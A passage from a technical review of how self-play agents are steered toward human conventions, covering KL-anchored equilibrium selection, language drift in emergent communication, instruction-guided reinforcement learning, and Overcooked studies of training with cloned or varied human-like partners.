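In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) study potential games. These games have a single function of everyone's actions, and whenever one player changes action, that player's payoff changes in proportion to the change in the function. Common-payoff games qualify, with the shared payoff as the function. They prove that agents who learn with an entropy reward always settle into quantal response equilibria in potential games, because each step increases a combination of the potential and the players' entropy. Where they settle depends on the entropy reward's strength and history. In two-action games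 where the players' interests are aligned, if the reward rises far enough and then falls back to zero, the players reach the risk-dominant equilibrium from any starting point. In the paper's Stag Hunt, this equilibrium is hunting hare, although hunting stag gives a payoff twice as high. Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that exploring in this way can raise or lower the players' payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game.

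A human anchor can reverse this. The penalty λ KL(π‖τ) is equivalent to an entropy reward plus a bonus of λ log τ(a) for action a. Each bonus depends only on the player's own action, so a potential game remains a potential game and the convergence result still applies. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 9, 8, 7 and 0, an anchor that puts 90% probability on stag gives stag a bonus 2.2λ larger than hare's. Above λ ≈ 1.52, only the stag convention remains, with both players hunting stag about 92% of the time. If λ then falls slowly to zero, they end up always hunting stag, which is an equilibrium of the original game.

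An anchor that hunts stag only 70% of the time has the opposite effect. Above λ ≈ 0.29 the stag convention disappears, and at λ = 1 the players hunt stag 0.2% of the time. At very large λ the players return toward 70%, but only because they copy the anchor and largely ignore the payoffs. Starting play at the anchor also fails to produce the stag convention. In a symmetric two-action game like this, players who start at the anchor move toward the best response to it, and stag is the better choice only when the other player hunts stag more than 7/8 of the time.

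Even a fairly clear human preference can therefore lead self-play to the other convention. A clone might give stag a probability of 70% because people's choices vary, or because its prediction is uncertain. Choosing hare is right for a single agent joining people whose choices do vary that much, but it is a serious mistake if they nearly always hunt stag.

When players disagree about which equilibrium is best, the outcome is less predictable. In Battle of the Sexes, Leonardos and Piliouras found that the same exploration schedule for one player could lead to either equilibrium, depending on the other player's schedule. In larger games, *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) finds that learning reaches a single fixed point above a critical exploration rate, but its behaviour varies below that rate.

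A uniform anchor can still help separate training runs agree. In Hanabi, *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) found that agents trained with an entropy weight of 0.01 got the highest self-play scores but very low cross-play scores. With a weight of 0.05, cross-play scores were almost as high as self-play scores. Much of this improvement probably comes from discouraging agents from committing early to arbitrary signals, but that does not steer them toward the signals people use. In the driving game, a strong enough uniform anchor makes both drivers choose sides at random.

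### Steering among zero-sum equilibria

*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026), a preprint from September, tests most directly whether an anchor can be used to choose an equilibrium. Leal calls the anchor the reference policy and treats it as a way to control which equilibrium the players reach. The experiments use regularised self-play, the family of methods behind DeepNash, which reached master level at the board game Stratego. In these methods, the players learn with a penalty for leaving the anchor, and the algorithm periodically resets the anchor to their current policy, a step Leal calls refinement.

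All the games are two-player zero-sum games with infinitely many equilibria. One is Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. A player who holds the jack, the lowest card, can bluff with any probability from 0 to 1/3 without leaving equilibrium, as long as they adjust the rest of their strategy to match. Five others are small games given as payoff tables. Four of these have families of equilibria with one adjustable number, and the fifth has a family with two. Leal can calculate every equilibrium and best response exactly, and so can check where training ended up.

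The proposed rule is that, as the penalty weakens, self-play reaches the equilibrium closest to the anchor:

minimise KL(σ‖τ) over all equilibria σ.

This is called the information projection of the anchor onto the set of equilibria. In games with several decisions, the divergence weights each decision by how often equilibrium play reaches it. With a uniform anchor, the closest equilibrium is the one with the highest entropy. Leal's earlier *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) found that regularised self-play ends up at this same equilibrium.

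For example, in matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player also has a safe option whose payoff is always zero. Any strategy for that player that plays heads and tails equally often is then part of an equilibrium, however often it plays safe. If the anchor plays heads 40% of the time, tails 10% and safe 50%, the closest equilibrium plays heads and tails 22% of the time each and safe 56%. The projection removes the imbalance between heads and tails, which an opponent could exploit, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the anchor.

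When Leal used an equilibrium as the anchor, training reached it almost exactly. The mean error in the adjustable probability was 0.002 with a fixed anchor and 0.007 with refinement. Exploitability, the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses, was close to zero in both cases. The starting policy made no difference. In Kuhn poker, players that started with a bluffing probability of 0.05 and an anchor of 0.30 ended at 0.30, and with the two numbers swapped, they ended at 0.05.

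Steering failed near the edge of some families of equilibria. In the game whose entropy changes most sharply across its equilibria, the adjustable probability can range from 0 to 1/3. When Leal requested 0.32, training ended near 0.19. The players had still reached an equilibrium with almost no exploitability, so checking exploitability alone would not reveal the error. In the game with two adjustable numbers, the six targets nearest one boundary had a mean error of 0.139, compared with 0.0012 for the other fifteen. With the settings from earlier work, some games did not converge, and in another the runs scattered along the family while appearing to have converged, so Leal had to use smaller steps in every game except Kuhn poker.

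An anchor that is not an equilibrium better resembles human data. Leal mixed equilibrium strategies with random play to make 75 such anchors, and the rule predicted the result with a mean error of 0.012. But keeping the anchor fixed left the players exploitable by 0.08 to 0.25 in Kuhn poker, where the first player loses 1/18, or 0.056, per hand if both play perfectly. Weakening the penalty made them less exploitable at first, but then training became unstable. Refinement avoids most of this exploitability because the anchor moves toward equilibrium along with the players. However, the rule is less reliable with refinement. For an anchor tilted toward cautious play, it predicted a bluffing probability of 0.029, but the actual probability was 0.115.

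### What carries over to cooperative games

In any game, if the anchor is already an equilibrium, it remains one after the penalty is added, whatever the value of λ. No player could gain by leaving it before, and leaving it now also incurs a penalty. A penalty anchored to human data that accurately record a convention therefore preserves that convention as an equilibrium, though other conventions may remain equilibria too.

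Leal's independence from the starting point relies on the penalty leaving exactly one equilibrium, which holds in two-player zero-sum games but not in cooperative games. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) reports a proof that extends the uniqueness result, for entropy rewards, to networks of players whose payoffs add up to zero. The matching game, which is cooperative, has two stable conventions at λ = 0.2, and the starting point determines which one the players reach.

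The projection rule also gives a poor answer in the matching game. The divergences from the 70% anchor are 0.36 for always A, 1.20 for always B and 0.09 for tossing a fair coin, so the rule selects the coin toss, the worst of the game's three equilibria. That equilibrium is unstable, so learning doesn't settle on it. Always A becomes the closest equilibrium only if the anchor chooses A more than 80% of the time. In a zero-sum game, the closest equilibrium is always as good as the rest, because mixing two equilibrium strategies gives another equilibrium with the same value, whereas mixing two conventions, such as always A and always B, usually gives a worse result than either.

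Refinement needs more care for the same reason. In the matching game at λ = 0.3, the first round of training moves both players from playing A 70% of the time to 98.3%, and a second round with the anchor reset there moves them to 99.9%. But if λ is 0.2 and the players start at 10% A, the first round moves them to the B convention, where they play A about 2% of the time. Once the anchor is reset there, the A convention no longer exists at that λ, so further training cannot recover what people actually do.

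Reaching the wrong equilibrium also has different consequences in a cooperative game. Leal's players lost nothing against an optimal opponent when they reached a different equilibrium from the one requested. But an agent that reaches the B convention and then joins people who choose A 70% of the time will match them 30% of the time instead of 70%. Leal's games also have at most 12 decision situations, and the calculations are exact, with no sampling. In Hanabi, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) found that an agent trained without human data scored worse with partners that were more strongly tied to human data, which suggests that anchor strength also changes conventions in large cooperative games.

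## Communication games: examples, unpaired data and written instructions

Agreeing on a shared code is the extreme case of a game with many equivalent equilibria. Suppose a speaker has to describe objects with six properties, such as shape and colour, each with ten possible values. With a vocabulary of 60 words, there are 60!, or about 10⁸², ways to give every value its own word. All of them let a listener who knows the code reconstruct the object perfectly, so an agent can't learn from self-play which word other people use for "red".

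One way to keep agents from inventing a private code is to teach them a human language first and then let them improve at the task through self-play. But self-play can undo what they learned.

### Language drift

Suppose two agents learn English from image captions, then play a game in which one describes an image and the other picks it from a group. If the speaker starts using "dog" for some cats and the listener adjusts, the pair still succeeds, but a person who hears "dog" will pick the wrong image. This is an example of language drift, in which self-play improves task success while the messages lose the meaning people give them.

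The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) distinguishes structural drift, which damages grammar, from semantic drift, which damages meaning. It also describes pragmatic drift, in which people interpret a message differently than the speaker expects. For example, a speaker might use "a man outdoors" to refer to a picture of a man with a dog when the other picture shows a man alone. The description is true, and a listener from the same training run would choose the right picture, but a person would probably choose the man alone. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) ranks pragmatic drift as the most severe kind.

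Researchers can measure drift directly if they know the correct language. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) used such a game, in which agents initially scored about 65% on both the task and correct word use. Two standard training methods raised both scores, but the task score ended higher than the language score. The listener must therefore have reconstructed some objects from incorrect messages.

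Keeping the messages fluent is not enough to prevent language drift. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) trained two translation systems together, one translating into English and the other out of it. Rewarding only the final translation made the English drift dramatically. With a language-model constraint on the English, its word frequencies still differed from those of real English. Tying the English to images preserved them better. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, a pretrained language model proposes whole descriptions, and the task reward affects only which one the speaker picks. This method gave the best results with people, but it would work poorly if the language model's proposals were only loosely tied to the image.

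### Examples first, then self-play

The order of training matters too. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, introduced the term "supervised self-play" for methods that combine self-play with training on recorded examples. They compared six schedules:

| Schedule | Training |
|---|---|
| Self-play first | Self-play until performance levels off, then examples |
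| Examples first | Examples until performance levels off, then self-play |
| Random | A weighted coin toss before each update decides between the two |
| Alternating | Examples first, then blocks of self-play and examples in turn |
| Alternating, frozen speaker | The same, but the speaker stops changing after the first phase |
| Alternating, partly frozen speaker | The same, but the speaker stops changing only at random times |

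They used two games. The first was the 60-word object game above, with an artificial target language. In the second, a listener had to pick one image out of ten from an English description written with a 100-word vocabulary. In both, the aim was to train a listener that understood speakers of the target language on new inputs.

Using all the examples before any self-play worked best. In the object game, this schedule needed the fewest examples to reach 95% accuracy. In the image game, it gave the highest accuracy with a fixed total of 10,000 examples.

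A smaller game with ten values and ten words shows why. When the agents first learned four of the words from examples, self-play gave the remaining words separate meanings, as the task requires. When self-play came first, the agents developed a complete code of their own, and the examples then corrected only the words they covered. Some corrected words now had the same meaning as uncorrected ones, so the code no longer solved the task.

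Self-play can only guess the words that the examples leave out, as in OSP's signalling test. If four of the ten words are known, guessing the other six at random gets one right on average. This may be why, in the 60-word game, self-play helped only when the agents started from at least 17 examples.

Starting with self-play worked less well than starting with examples, even under ideal conditions. Lowe and colleagues generated 50 artificial languages with the same structure as the target language, as if self-play had discovered everything except which word meant what. An agent that learned from these languages and then from examples needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as an agent distilled from 50 agents that had started with examples.

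In the image game, however, the schedule that stopped the examples once self-play began did much worse than the others that started with examples. Under the alternating schedule, each block of self-play usually lowered accuracy on English descriptions, and the next block of examples raised it above its previous level. Freezing the speaker helped slightly, probably by limiting drift. Lowe and colleagues found only small differences among the alternating schedules and did not know whether the ranking would hold in other games.

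Training several agents and combining them also helped. Fifty agents trained on the same 10,000 examples often disagreed about an image and did slightly better with their own partners than with others. A single agent trained to imitate all 50 understood English descriptions better than an agent from one run, and a majority vote of the 50 did better still. This is probably because the agents agreed where the examples settled the meaning and guessed differently elsewhere, so voting cancelled some of the guesses.

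### Learning from messages without their context

Examples are hard to collect if the reason for a message is private. Someone listening to a radio channel hears what the operators say without seeing what they are looking at. Tucker and colleagues use such recordings, which they call unpaired data, to reduce the number of complete examples an agent needs. Their method, adversarial self-play (ASP), minimises a loss with three terms:

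L(θ) = L_self-play(θ) + λ₀ L_paired(θ, P) + λ₁ L_unpaired(θ, U).

Here θ stands for the parameters of the agent's network, P for the paired examples and U for the unpaired outputs. The first term falls as the agent does better at the task in self-play. The second is the mean squared error between the agent's outputs and the recorded ones for the same inputs. The third depends on a discriminator, a separate network that learns to distinguish the group's outputs from the agent's. This term falls when the discriminator makes more mistakes, so training pushes the agent to produce outputs that look like the group's.

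The discriminator doesn't receive the inputs, so training against it can teach the agent how often the group uses each message but not what the messages mean. Matching those frequencies still rules out many policies. With 12 equally likely situations and three possible messages, there are 3¹², or 531,441, deterministic policies. If the group uses each message in four situations, 34,650 policies have the right frequencies. If it uses one message in ten situations and each of the others in one, only 132 do.

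The same reasoning applies to OSP's test with 20 symbols and three landmarks. The table covers the case where each landmark has one symbol, all three landmarks are equally likely to be the goal, and the unpaired recordings include all three symbols.

| Evidence | Codes that fit it |
|---|---|
| None | 6,840 |
| One pair | 342 |
| Two pairs | 18 |
| Unpaired messages | 6 |
| Unpaired messages and one pair | 2 |
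| Unpaired messages and two pairs | 1 |

Unpaired messages show which three symbols are in use, and a few pairs then show which landmark each symbol refers to. If each landmark were the goal with a different frequency, the frequencies of the symbols could be enough to work out the whole code without any pairs.

Tucker and colleagues tested in three tasks whether a new agent trained with ASP could work with one that had trained separately. In the first task, a speaker sees an actor's position and sends it a vector of 128 numbers at each of 40 steps, and the actor has to reach a fixed target. ASP had 4,096 unpaired messages. With two, three or four position-message pairs, it did significantly better than both OSP and cloning. With no pairs, OSP is ordinary self-play, which did not solve the problem. Adding the unpaired messages did not solve it either, because the discriminator could not match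 messages to positions.

The second task used autoencoders, networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a code of a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. The test joined an encoder from one network to a decoder from another. When the code had two numbers per image, ASP without pairs reproduced the overall shape of the existing code but assigned the wrong handwritten digits to its clusters. Eight pairs were enough to correct this. When the code had 32 numbers, 32 pairs gave reconstructions nearly as good as those from an encoder and decoder trained together.

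In the third task, three agents with different ID numbers exchanged messages and then chose levers according to the order of their IDs. ASP had a significantly lower error than OSP with four, six and eight pairs.

In each task, for at least one number of pairs, ASP did as well as the other methods did with twice as many. But this comparison leaves out the effort of collecting the unpaired examples, which numbered in the thousands in the first two tasks. Also, the partners were trained networks rather than people. An unpaired sample that is too small can do harm, because the discriminator pushes the agent to use only the few messages in it. Tucker and colleagues saw this in early development and responded by collecting more unpaired data and giving the discriminator less weight. The warning sign is that the discriminator accepts the agent's messages while the agent's self-play score falls.

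### Replacing recordings with a written instruction

If people can describe a convention in a sentence or two, an agent may not need recordings of people following it. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, give a language model a written instruction and use the model's answers as the anchor policy. Their method, instructRL, describes the current situation and each possible action in words, and the language model assigns each action a probability p(a | τ), where τ is what the agent has observed and done so far.

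One version uses Q-learning, in which Q(τ, a) estimates the future reward from taking action a after history τ. The update is

Q(τₜ, aₜ) ← rₜ + γQ(τₜ₊₁, a′), with a′ = argmaxₐ [Q(τₜ₊₁, a) + λ log p(a | τₜ₊₁)],

where rₜ is the immediate reward and γ discounts later rewards. The language model affects which action the agent expects to take next but adds nothing to the reward itself. The agent uses the same bracketed sum to choose its moves, apart from some random exploration. This amounts to always taking the most likely action under the KL-penalised best response, with Q as the payoff. Another version uses a KL penalty directly. The paper prints its objective with the wrong sign on the penalty, but the loss it gives for training is correct.

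Hu and Sadigh first tried the method in a small signalling game called Say-Select. Alice can see which of five balls are worth +1 and which are worth −1. Bob cannot, but he hears Alice say a number from 1 to 5 and then takes a ball or ends the game. Each ball he takes goes back on the table with a value of −1. The natural solution is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and to quit when she repeats a number, since that ball is now worth −1. Ordinary Q-learning also gets perfect scores, but with mappings that a person would find arbitrary.

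Bob's instruction was "I should select the same number as my partner", and only Bob's training used the language model. All ten runs reached the natural solution. The instruction does not mention quitting, and the 6-billion-parameter language model could not determine when to quit. Alice and Bob learned that from the rewards.

In Hanabi, experienced players often use colour hints to mean "play this card" and rank hints to mean "save this card", but the reverse works equally well. Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction for each convention. For every combination of a partner's last move and a possible reply, they asked GPT-3.5 whether the agent should make that reply, and recorded a yes or no. At the start of Q-learning, a yes was worth only 0.15 points more than a no, in a game with a maximum score of 25, and the difference fell below 0.01 by the end of training. This was still enough to make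 agents rely mainly on the kind of hint in their instruction. In self-play, they scored 23.78 with the colour instruction and 23.92 with the rank instruction, compared with 23.96 for ordinary Q-learning. Agents from different runs with the same instruction worked together almost as well.

Such a small nudge probably worked because every training run started from a policy that used both kinds of hint only for their literal information and had no conventions of its own. Adding the language model's preferences to an ordinary Q-learning agent after training barely helped. Its score rose from 21.13 to 21.30 with agents trained on the rank instruction, and from 21.86 to 22.04 with those trained on the colour instruction.

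With simpler wording of the instructions, GPT-3.5 got about 3% of the questions wrong, but the resulting agents lost only about 0.05 points when paired with agents trained on the original wording. With the original wording, its answers exactly matched those of a short hand-written rule, so in this test the language model saved programming work but added no information about how people play.

InstructRL replaces human behavioural data with a written instruction. Training on paired examples requires a record of each message and the situation behind it, while unpaired data require only the messages. InstructRL steers self-play well without any recordings, but the person who writes the instruction has to know the convention, or discover it if it is unstated, and describe it. The human partner also has to follow it. Ten people who played with the Hanabi agents averaged 18.7 points when they had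 read the agent's instruction and 7.8 when they had not.

### Language models as a guide to human conventions

A language model that could already predict which options people find natural could make an instruction unnecessary. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with about 50 people in each of two earlier experiments, in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players had to choose the same answer from a list without communicating. The models agreed with each other about as often as people did on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly less often on the Nottingham ones.

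The score was the chance that two randomly chosen players in the same group gave the same answer, so models could score well by agreeing on options that people would not choose. Aharon and colleagues found that the models favoured central options in Nottingham, while people used a wider range of cues. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above. More reasoning did not help, and one model often wrote a long justification before choosing something like the first option in a shuffled list.

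Arbitrary signals are a harder test, because people may have no convention for them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell Bob which it is. Bob earns the pair 10 points for a correct guess and loses them 10 for a wrong one. Alice can instead give up 5 points to show him the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. If Bob is going to guess, signalling is better only when Alice is more than 75% sure that he will read the light as she intends.

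Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat". In one game, GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog" and called that the natural convention. Pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5 points. Agents that wrote their strategies as code often relied on alphabetical order, but others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and reached the opposite convention. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 show the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

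Models that start from the same training can end up with compatible strategies. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), language models fine-tuned in separate runs tended to settle on one equilibrium. When paired across runs, they still achieved their objectives after two rounds of messages. This is evidence that the models' strategies were compatible with each other, but people may use a different equilibrium.

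The best evidence that language models share human conventions comes from the game Hint-Guess, in which the meanings of the hints and cards are related. Hayler and colleagues found that models that chose one move at a time matched human scores and used the same strategies as people, such as assuming that an unfamiliar hint refers to an unfamiliar object. Models that wrote a complete strategy as code did poorly and used arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order.

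Hayler and colleagues also gave all the agents the same written principles for avoiding any signal whose meaning could equally well be reversed. Unlike Hu and Sadigh's instructions, these principles did not specify a convention to follow. The agents then consistently chose the guaranteed 5 points in the cat-and-dog game, and GPT-5.2 failed less often in five of the nine games tested. But in games where partners could have established a convention as they played, the principles made the agents keep choosing the safe option.

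## Overcooked: responding to a fitted model of people instead of assuming an equilibrium

In OSP and in self-play with a KL penalty, the agent's simulated partner learns along with the agent. The main alternative is to fit a model to records of human play, use it as a fixed partner in the simulated environment, and train the agent to earn as much reward as possible with it. If people play badly or inconsistently, the agent practises with a partner that does the same.

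In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this approach in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. They dropped OSP's assumption that people play an equilibrium, to allow for human mistakes.

### Making the human model part of the environment

Let h(b | s) be the probability that a person takes action b in state s, and let ĥ be the fitted model of h. If the agent takes action a, the probability that the next state is s′ becomes

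T_ĥ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ĥ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b),

where T gives the game's own probabilities once both players have moved. The rewards average over the partner's actions in the same way. The partner is now part of the rules, so the agent faces a one-player problem:

maximise J(π, ĥ) over the agent's policies π.

Responding to a fitted model of people removes the problem of selecting an equilibrium. In the matching game, if people choose A 70% of the time, the best response is always to choose A, whatever policy training starts from. A model can have several best responses, but they all have the same expected reward when paired with it.

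But ĥ has to be accurate in the situations the agent creates. During training, the agent tries many things that people never did, and a cloned model has no data on how people would react to them. Suppose nobody in the records ever stood in a doorway, and the clone happens to step aside for anyone who does. The agent may learn to stand in doorways and then collide with a real person who doesn't step aside. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit such errors.

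A simple bound shows how much accuracy a guarantee would need. Suppose that, in every state the agent reaches with a person, the model's action probabilities are close enough to the person's that the two need to act differently at most a fraction ε of the time. Over T steps they then act identically throughout with probability at least 1 − Tε. If a game's total reward lies between 0 and G, it follows that

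|J(π, h) − J(π, ĥ)| ≤ TεG.

For a game of 400 steps, the bound is useless once ε reaches 0.25%. A cloned model is very unlikely to have an error below that, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

### The kitchen and the cloned partner

Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens:

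| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some tasks than for others |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks have to travel around the same narrow loop |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can deliver a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across the counter beats carrying them around it |

They recorded pairs of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. After discarding games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, they had 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They split these at random into two groups and cloned a policy from each. One clone became the agent's training partner, and the other, the human proxy, stood in for people in simulated tests. The agent is therefore never tested with its exact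 training partner, but both clones come from the same filtered pool of competent players.

The clones were crude and sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues made them act at random after three steps in one position. When paired with copies of themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

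The comparison agents used no human data. One learned by ordinary self-play. Others came from population-based training, in which three agents learned by playing with each other, and an altered copy of the best agent regularly replaced the worst.

Training with the clone from the beginning often failed because the agent learned to let the clone do all the work. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, Carroll and colleagues therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the copy of the agent with the clone, so that the agent learned to cook before adjusting to a more human-like partner.

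When paired with the human proxy, the self-play and population agents scored far worse than with their own training partners, and struggled to match the plain clone's score. The agent trained with the clone did much better. It still scored lower than an agent trained with the proxy itself, and the difference measures how much the model's inaccuracy lowered the score.

That loss was larger for planners, which search ahead for good moves instead of learning a policy. A planner given the exact proxy did well, but one that used the clone to predict the proxy could do very badly. Both partners acted deterministically in this test, so when the pair got stuck in a loop, they stayed in it for the rest of the game.

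Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people each play all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for the best score in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). This analysis left out 41 games, many because people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With all the data included, the advantage over the self-play agent was just short of significant (p = 0.06).

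The differences were smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned this and stayed out of its way, which the human proxy could not do.

### When an agent expects an optimal partner

A self-play agent's policy is a best response to a skilled copy of itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, a mistake by the other player can only help the agent, but in a common-payoff game it lowers the payoff for both. In a small example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent aims for a payoff of 8, which it gets only if its partner makes the best move. If the partner makes the other move, both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

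In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot. People used both, so the agent would wait for its partner to collect soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, agents trained without human data usually relied on everyone moving in one direction for each part of the task, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The clone-trained agent kept to its own route when carrying a plate to collect soup, but usually adapted to the person's route when carrying onions.

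These failures could come from mismatched conventions or from unfamiliar situations. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with one encounters a wider range of states. Perhaps any erratic partner would have helped as much. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because a planner can handle any state and still did badly when it assumed an optimal partner. But they accepted that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance.

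Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested this idea between agents. They trained ten agents separately by ordinary self-play. Ten others began their practice games from positions that had come up when agents from different runs played together. These agents still practised only with copies of themselves, so they had no chance to agree on a convention with agents from other runs. The table shows average scores:

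| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: other runs | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from poor coverage of states, and that the game is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for coordination between strangers. Their scores support this well in Forced Coordination, where the varied starts almost eliminated the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. In Coordination Ring, the gap fell only from 118 points to 71, and conflicting conventions may explain some of what remains. People may also use conventions that none of the ten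 agents discovered.

The result still complicates how we read the human studies, because an agent that does well with people may have learned their conventions or may just keep working when someone leaves a plate on an unusual counter. Gessler and colleagues built a new version of the game in which some players have information that others lack, so partners need to communicate and broad coverage of states is not enough. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) likewise found larger differences between methods in kitchens that require the cooks to interact more often.

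### Varied partners without human data

If variety is what matters, researchers can produce it without recording anyone. Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), trained 32 agents by self-play from different random seeds. They saved each agent at the start of training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. The seeds produce different conventions, and the saved versions differ in skill. A new agent then trains with all 96 fixed policies, maximising its average score:

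(1/96) Σₖ J(π, πₖ).

Fictitious co-play, introduced by Strouse and colleagues, still trains a best response to a model of people, but the model is a collection of invented partners. The agent does not know which partner it has, so it has to watch what the partner does and respond.

The agent averaged 10.6 deliveries per game with a human proxy when it had trained with early, unskilled versions of its partners as well as the finished ones, but only 4.7 when it had trained with just the finished ones. Adding partners with different network designs did not help further. The early versions probably prepared the agent for people who often stand still, as participants did in the human study.

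In that study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games. Teams with the co-play agent delivered more soup than teams with self-play, population or clone-trained agents (p < 0.001), and participants preferred the co-play agent to the others. It also divided its work between the two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. An agent doesn't need human data to learn this flexibility, because it can see which pot its partner is using.

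However, every partner in the population has learned to maximise the game's score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of human behaviour that this leaves out. In the Distant Tomato kitchen, cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are farther away. All the self-play partners learned to make onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the co-play agent added onions and ruined it.

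Their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each simulated partner its own reward:

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(s, a₁, a₂).

Each φₖ records an event, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and the weights wₖ are random. A partner with a negative weight on onions learns to avoid them. The agent that trains with these partners still maximises the real score. Yu and colleagues keep partners that behave clearly differently from one another and add an equal number of ordinary ones, for a total of 36.

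They prove that any fixed human policy belongs to an equilibrium under some hidden reward. If the hidden reward is always zero, every policy is a best response for the partner, so any policy the partner uses forms an equilibrium with the agent's best response to it. Because the equilibrium assumption allows any human policy, it doesn't predict how people behave. The method's success therefore depends on which events and weights the researchers choose, and the choice of events already draws on knowledge of what people might care about.

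With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the hidden-utility agent scored 278 points in Distant Tomato, while the best of three other agents scored 23. Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents, clearly preferring the hidden-utility agent, and then tried to score as highly as possible. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that added tomatoes to a pot that already held some. With people who preferred onions, it scored 340, about the same as the co-play agent's 344. In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, it scored 383, and the others scored at most 324. In two of the simpler onion-only kitchens, all the methods did about equally well.

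Training in varied kitchens can also help. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a population by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that population in more such kitchens. The agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In games with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it scored higher than five other agents, including one trained by fictitious co-play, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other agents had trained in the kitchen used in each test.

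Varied environments alone were not enough in a simpler task where two players had to meet at one of two goals. With new partners and new goal positions, an agent trained by self-play across many environments scored about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) instead varied the partners by making them suboptimal in different ways, and found in a trial with 40 participants that this also prepared agents to play with people.

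### Using human data to choose the simulated partners

A clone represents one typical person, and Yu and colleagues found that games played by clones cover only a narrow part of what people do. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, instead learn a whole space of partners. Their method, GAMMA, trains an encoder that compresses a recorded game τ into 16 numbers, z, and a decoder that predicts a player's next action from z and the game so far. The two networks maximise

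E[Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, τ₀…ₜ₋₁)] − β KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I)).

The log-probability term makes the predictions accurate. The KL term, which the paper prints with the wrong sign, keeps the encoder's output q close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random z is likely to produce a plausible partner. The agent then trains with a newly sampled partner in each game, and some of these partners fall between those in the data.

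Liang and colleagues use human data to steer the sampling. They first train the networks on 100,000 simulated games, then encode a few dozen human games and average the results to get z̄, the centre of the region that human play occupies. Drawing z from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I) gives partners that are just as varied but more like people. They also adjust the networks to predict the human games better. The human data affect only which partners the agent practises with, whereas an anchor policy limits how far the agent's own behaviour can move from human play.

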